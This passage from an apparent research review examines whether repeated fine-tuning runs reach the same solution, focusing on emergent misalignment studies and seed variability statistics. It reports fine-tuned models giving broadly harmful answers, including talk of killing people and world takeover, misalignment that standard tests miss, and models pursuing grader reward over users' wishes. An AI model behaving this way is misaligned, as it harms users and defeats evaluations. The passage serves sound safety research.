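For the Qwen2.5 models, the share of 500 perturbations that matched or beat the original model rose with model size. Between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, it went from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a number puzzle. The perturbed models that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others, and Gan and Isola describe the surroundings of a large pretrained model as a thicket of specialists. They used this finding to build a method that tests up to 5,000 perturbations on 200 examples, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement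 learning methods given the same amount of training computation.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the premise that reruns cover the alternatives. Ten fine-tuning runs might agree while thousands of different specialists lie close to where they all started, but the reported densities could partly reflect chance. If a perturbation only turned a few right answers into wrong ones and a few wrong ones into right ones by chance, about half of all perturbed models would match or beat the original. A share of 60% or 64% is not far above that, and much of the rise from 0% could mean that larger models tolerate noise better. The density also rose with size for improvements of five points, which is harder to put down to luck. Gan and Isola also infer specialisation from low correlations between a perturbation's ranks on different tasks, but ranks that were mostly luck would have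 low correlations too.

Some of the specialists had also learned only how to format an answer. On GSM8K, with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, the vote was 86.7% accurate. Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points of this to problems that the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 points to problems that it had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether they depended on perturbing the weights. Without changing the weights, they added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the model's vocabulary, so that one copy might slightly prefer "so" and another "therefore" throughout. Then they selected and voted as before. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they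 perturbed the weights with the same number of candidates. When they gave both methods 5,000 candidates and the original settings, the results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Dufour and colleagues attribute most of the gain to variety, selection and voting. With the same OLMo model, a plain majority vote among randomly sampled answers from the original weights got 92.1% on Countdown, about the same as the 91.7% from perturbed weights. The vote's success is therefore poor evidence for separate solutions in weight space. These results show that the gains don't require the specialists, but they don't rule out that the specialists exist.

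Solution density measures volume, which may not predict where fine-tuning ends up. Gan and Isola's perturbations go in random directions, while fine-tuning follows the gradient of one loss, and seeds change its path in ways that may have little in common with random noise. A specialist could occupy a tenth of the neighbourhood and still have a capture probability near zero. Fine-tuning might also reliably reach a model that 5,000 random perturbations would never hit, and it must do so when it teaches something that no nearby model can do.

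## Narrow fine-tuning that repeatedly produces broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on examples of insecure code. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including talk of killing people and taking over the world. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**. Others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

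Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data has produced broad misalignment in many separate training runs, but recent studies cast some doubt on whether such data always lead a model to the same broadly harmful solution. Researchers repeat the training with new seeds, vary the learning rate to try to reach a different minimum, swap the data, and compare the resulting models in more detail.

### How often a new seed gives the same result

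The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own replication with the eight questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code.

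Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for all but one model, and trained matching models on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. The table gives the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's for the six models with a significant difference on at least one seed.

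| Model | Gap with seed 100 | p-value | Gap with seed 200 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | < 0.001 | 4.42 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | < 0.001 | 1.21 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.051 | 2.06 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 0.205 | 2.29 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 0.192 | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.057 | −0.37 | 0.038 |

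Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent if the insecure model is significantly worse with both seeds. Only the first two models meet this standard, and the next three are significantly worse with only one seed. So training on insecure code doesn't reliably lead to broad misalignment in most of the open models tested.

Significance with only one of two seeds is weak evidence that the runs differ, though. Judging by the p-values, the difference between the two gaps for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has a standard error of about 1.4, which is larger than the difference. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs count as agreeing even though they are further apart than the two Llama-3.1-70B runs, which count as disagreeing. Two successes are also weak evidence that a third run would succeed, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a recipe that fails up to 78% of the time.

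A side effect can also have the same direction across seeds but differ in size. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a certain style made its answers more stereotyped by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. If there were no real effect, three runs would still all move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Testing one finished model twice changed the result by only 0.013 points, so the measurement was stable. The paper gives a range instead of a single figure. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds but reports the mean, which can't show whether one of the three runs behaved differently.

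### A search for other minima

Instead of rerunning one recipe, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, deliberately looked for a different solution. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on risky financial advice. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a schedule changes it as training goes on. They tried three types of schedule:

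- **Cosine:** the learning rate falls smoothly, following part of a cosine curve.
- **Cosine with restarts:** the rate falls, jumps back up and falls again.
- **Cyclic:** the rate repeatedly rises and falls. In one version the swings stay the same size, in another they halve each cycle, and in a third they shrink exponentially.

For the two cosine schedules, the warm-up also varied, lasting 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. A burst of large updates can move a run from one valley of the loss landscape to another, so runs with different schedules might end at different minima.

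Finding a run that is less misaligned than the others would not be enough, because it might simply have learned less. Zhang and colleagues had found that misalignment usually grows as the training loss falls. They therefore looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the bad advice better and was nevertheless better aligned. If run $i$ has training loss $L_i$ and average alignment score $S_i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, their **Max Score Difference** is

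$$D=\max\{\,S_A-S_B \;:\; L_A<L_B\ \text{and}\ S_A>S_B\,\}.$$

For example, if run A has a loss of 1.0 and a score of 60, and run B has a loss of 1.1 and a score of 50, then $D$ is at least 10. A large $D$ might mean run A reached a minimum where the model gives bad financial advice but behaves better elsewhere.

On the 24 questions that Zhang and colleagues took from Betley and colleagues' work, $D$ was about 16 to 17 points, which looks like a discovery. They then tried larger sets of questions, and it mostly went away. These are the results for a score that measures how harmless the answers are:

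| Number of questions | $D$ on general user questions | $D$ on questions about harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.76 | 15.72 |
| 50 | 10.18 | 9.55 |
| 100 | 8.71 | 4.92 |
| 200 | 4.05 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.14 |

$D$ is a maximum over many pairs, so its value depends on whichever two runs happen to be furthest apart in the right direction. With few questions, one run can look much better than another because the set happens to contain questions it handles well. These chance differences average out as questions are added, leaving mostly the general trend. On the questions about harm, the correlation between training loss and harmlessness rose from 0.45 with 24 questions to 0.75 with 320.

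The gap of nearly 16 points came from the chance choice of questions. Each model answered each question about harm 100 times, so its average over 24 questions comes from 2,400 answers. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so the standard error of that average is at most about one point. The gap is far too large to be noise from sampling the answers. If every run answered the same questions, some runs behaved quite differently on those 24, and the differences cancelled out over the full set. The schedules seem to have changed how the model answered particular questions while barely changing its overall average.

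Zhang and colleagues conclude that their runs may have all reached the same minimum or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. The average score is consistent with both. They didn't measure loss barriers between the finished models, which would have been a natural next test.

### What a failed search is worth

Training runs that search for a better-aligned solution and fail can be much stronger evidence that none exists than the same number of plain reruns. Suppose that, if such a solution exists, a plain rerun has a 1% chance of reaching it and a run with an unusual schedule has a 20% chance. Ten plain reruns that all miss it then raise the odds that no such solution exists by a factor of only 1.1, while ten misses with unusual schedules raise them by a factor of 9.3.

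This advantage depends on the schedules making other solutions easier to reach, and it isn't clear that they do. Zhang and colleagues didn't try their schedules on a problem with a known second solution. The adversarial starts and diversity penalties in the previous section are more convincing because they did find alternatives. In the example training curves, cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar losses throughout, and the losses for the cosine schedules became similar by the end. So the search may not have pushed the runs very far apart.

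The search also started every run from the same model, used LoRA, and trained on the same financial advice with the same loss function. It could easily miss a solution that needs a different kind of nudge, as in the attractor argument. And since $D$ only registers runs with better scores, the search would have missed a run that was equally misaligned in a different way.

A narrower solution may exist. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who compared broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the training topic and found the broad solution much easier to reach. If so, the runs may agree because the training recipe favours the broad solution, as with the 160 networks that all relied on the digit.

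Schreiber and Goldstein got a similar result by stopping early. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its final tendency to write insecure code with one seed and all of it with the other, and neither run yet showed significant broad misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so the seed affected the timing even though both runs ended up misaligned. They couldn't save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the coding behaviour.

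These results don't contradict the schedule search. Zhang and colleagues were looking for a better-aligned model with an equal or lower training loss, and a model whose training is stopped early will usually have a higher loss. Whether that model counts as another solution depends on whether "solution" means fitting the training text as closely as possible or just learning the task.

### Changing the data instead of the seed

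A result can depend on something peculiar to one dataset, which new data can reveal but new seeds can't.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, and then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned, as expected. In the second, about 40 safe examples reversed most of the effect. The third stage did not bring the misalignment back, so the safe advice appeared to have made the model resistant to it.

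They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the third stage misaligned the model again. A hundred runs with different seeds on the original data might all have shown the same apparent immunity, and someone who looked only at their agreement would have been very confident that the immunity was real.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggests. Their evidence of brittleness is stronger for the recovery than for the misalignment itself, which appeared with both LoRA setups when they first trained on risky advice. The paper is also unclear about how quickly the model recovers once the lengths match. According to the abstract, rapid recovery largely disappears, but a figure caption still describes recovery soon after the change.

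The training topic can matter far more than the seed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, while fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only two. Part of the difference comes from the test, because several of its sentences are about safety and harm, which overlap with medical advice.

Different datasets can also lead to similar changes inside a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They wanted to know whether the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, were responsible each time. Their method had four steps:

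1. For each fine-tuned model, find the average difference between its activations on misaligned answers and on aligned answers to the same questions. This gives a direction associated with misalignment.
2. Copy the output of one attention head from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measure how far this moves the original model's activations towards that direction.
3. Repeat for all 368 heads before the chosen layer, and keep the top five.
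4. In the fine-tuned model, replace the outputs of those five heads with the original model's, and see whether it gives fewer misaligned answers.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. All the top heads came from six layers with 96 heads between them. If each top five were a random choice from those 96, the expected number of heads common to all three lists would be about 0.01. Replacing the top five heads also had a substantial effect:

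| Training data | Misaligned answers before (%) | After replacing the top five heads (%) | After replacing random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The shared heads were partly interchangeable too. When Haseeb and Tahir moved their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, they recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. (Both this test and the one in the table used only nine questions.)

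This is decent evidence that the three datasets act partly through the same components of this model. But two features of the experiment made agreement more likely. The directions for all three models came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. All three runs also used seed 0. If that seed set the adapters' starting values, the runs began with the same random matrix $A$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first update changes only $B$, so the earliest changes in every run would depend on the same few directions in each layer's input. Haseeb and Tahir say independent training seeds are still needed to establish whether the same heads recur.

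### Equal rates and different behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment score each model by the share of its answers that a judge considers misaligned. As with the BERT models, runs with the same score can behave very differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. It covered 104 models, produced by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets.

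If a behaviour occurs at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, their measure of the change is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the fraction of the possible increase that took place. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%.

The single rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was a good guide to the average change across the eight behaviours (rank correlation 0.84) but a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median difference on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when one model was tested twice on different samples of questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18.

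Most of the largest differences were in deception. These call for some caution because the models already deceived 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so a modest rise in the raw rate becomes a large $\Delta$.

Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so their pairs differ in the model, the data or both. The pairs therefore don't show that two runs of one recipe with different seeds would have different profiles. But they do show that equal rates are poor evidence of equal behaviour, so finding the same rate with five seeds doesn't rule out such differences.

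They acknowledge that their confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that this matters when comparing separately trained models, because resampling the questions can't show how much the difference between the models would change if they were retrained. The paper estimates the variation between runs from recipes with several seeds and adds it to the uncertainty for recipes with only one. This is better than leaving it out, but it assumes that every recipe varies by about the same amount, which the two-seed results above give some reason to doubt.

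A model can pass the usual test and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time. Some misaligned answers returned when the prompt resembled the insecure code it was trained on, but they were still uncommon.

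The same problem affects early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts on models whose training had stopped before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, so stopping early may have led to a different outcome. But Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, so stopping early may only have hidden the misalignment from the standard test.

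### What five repeated fine-tunes can support

Researchers who can run each setting only once sometimes repeat a single setting a few times to see how much the results vary. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They were studying a different problem: whether models do what they think an automatic grader will reward, even when users or developers want something else. They fine-tuned one model on invented documents describing, for instance, a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. They then fine-tuned a second model with the preferences swapped and compared the code the two models wrote.

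For the check, they trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five times on one such setting and recorded how often it built lists with a comprehension, a compact expression, instead of a loop. The rate was between 82% and 88% partway through training and between 82% and 86% at the end. Effects elsewhere in the paper are typically 30 to 60 percentage points, so they consider a single run a reasonable estimate for this kind of setting.

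Each rate came from about 200 to 245 answers. With samples of that size, five identical models would typically have rates spread over nearly six points, so the check found no clear variation from training. If the variation between runs is roughly bell-shaped, the final results are compatible with a standard deviation from retraining of up to about three points, which is far too little to explain an effect of 30 points.

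Five runs are much less informative about rare outcomes. If one run in ten ended up writing mostly loops, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did. Even when all five runs agree, the bound allows a different outcome in up to 45% of runs. The check is good evidence that typical runs are close together, but it can't rule out that some runs differ.

The five runs also differed less than independent runs would have. Højmark and colleagues varied the documents between runs but not the optimiser's seed, so the runs were not exact repeats of one another. The pool of documents was only about 20% larger than each run needed, so any two runs shared 81% to 84% of their documents. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the observed spread as a lower bound on the spread that independently drawn documents would produce.

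They also note that the check covers only one setting and one model, and doesn't measure variation across optimiser seeds. It used an earlier recipe than the final one, with a higher learning rate and ordinary web text mixed into the training data. They chose this setting because it had varied the most in earlier experiments, which makes the small spread more reassuring. Changing the total amount of training text, rather than swapping some documents for others, did shift the model's behaviour, so they kept that amount fixed in their later experiments.
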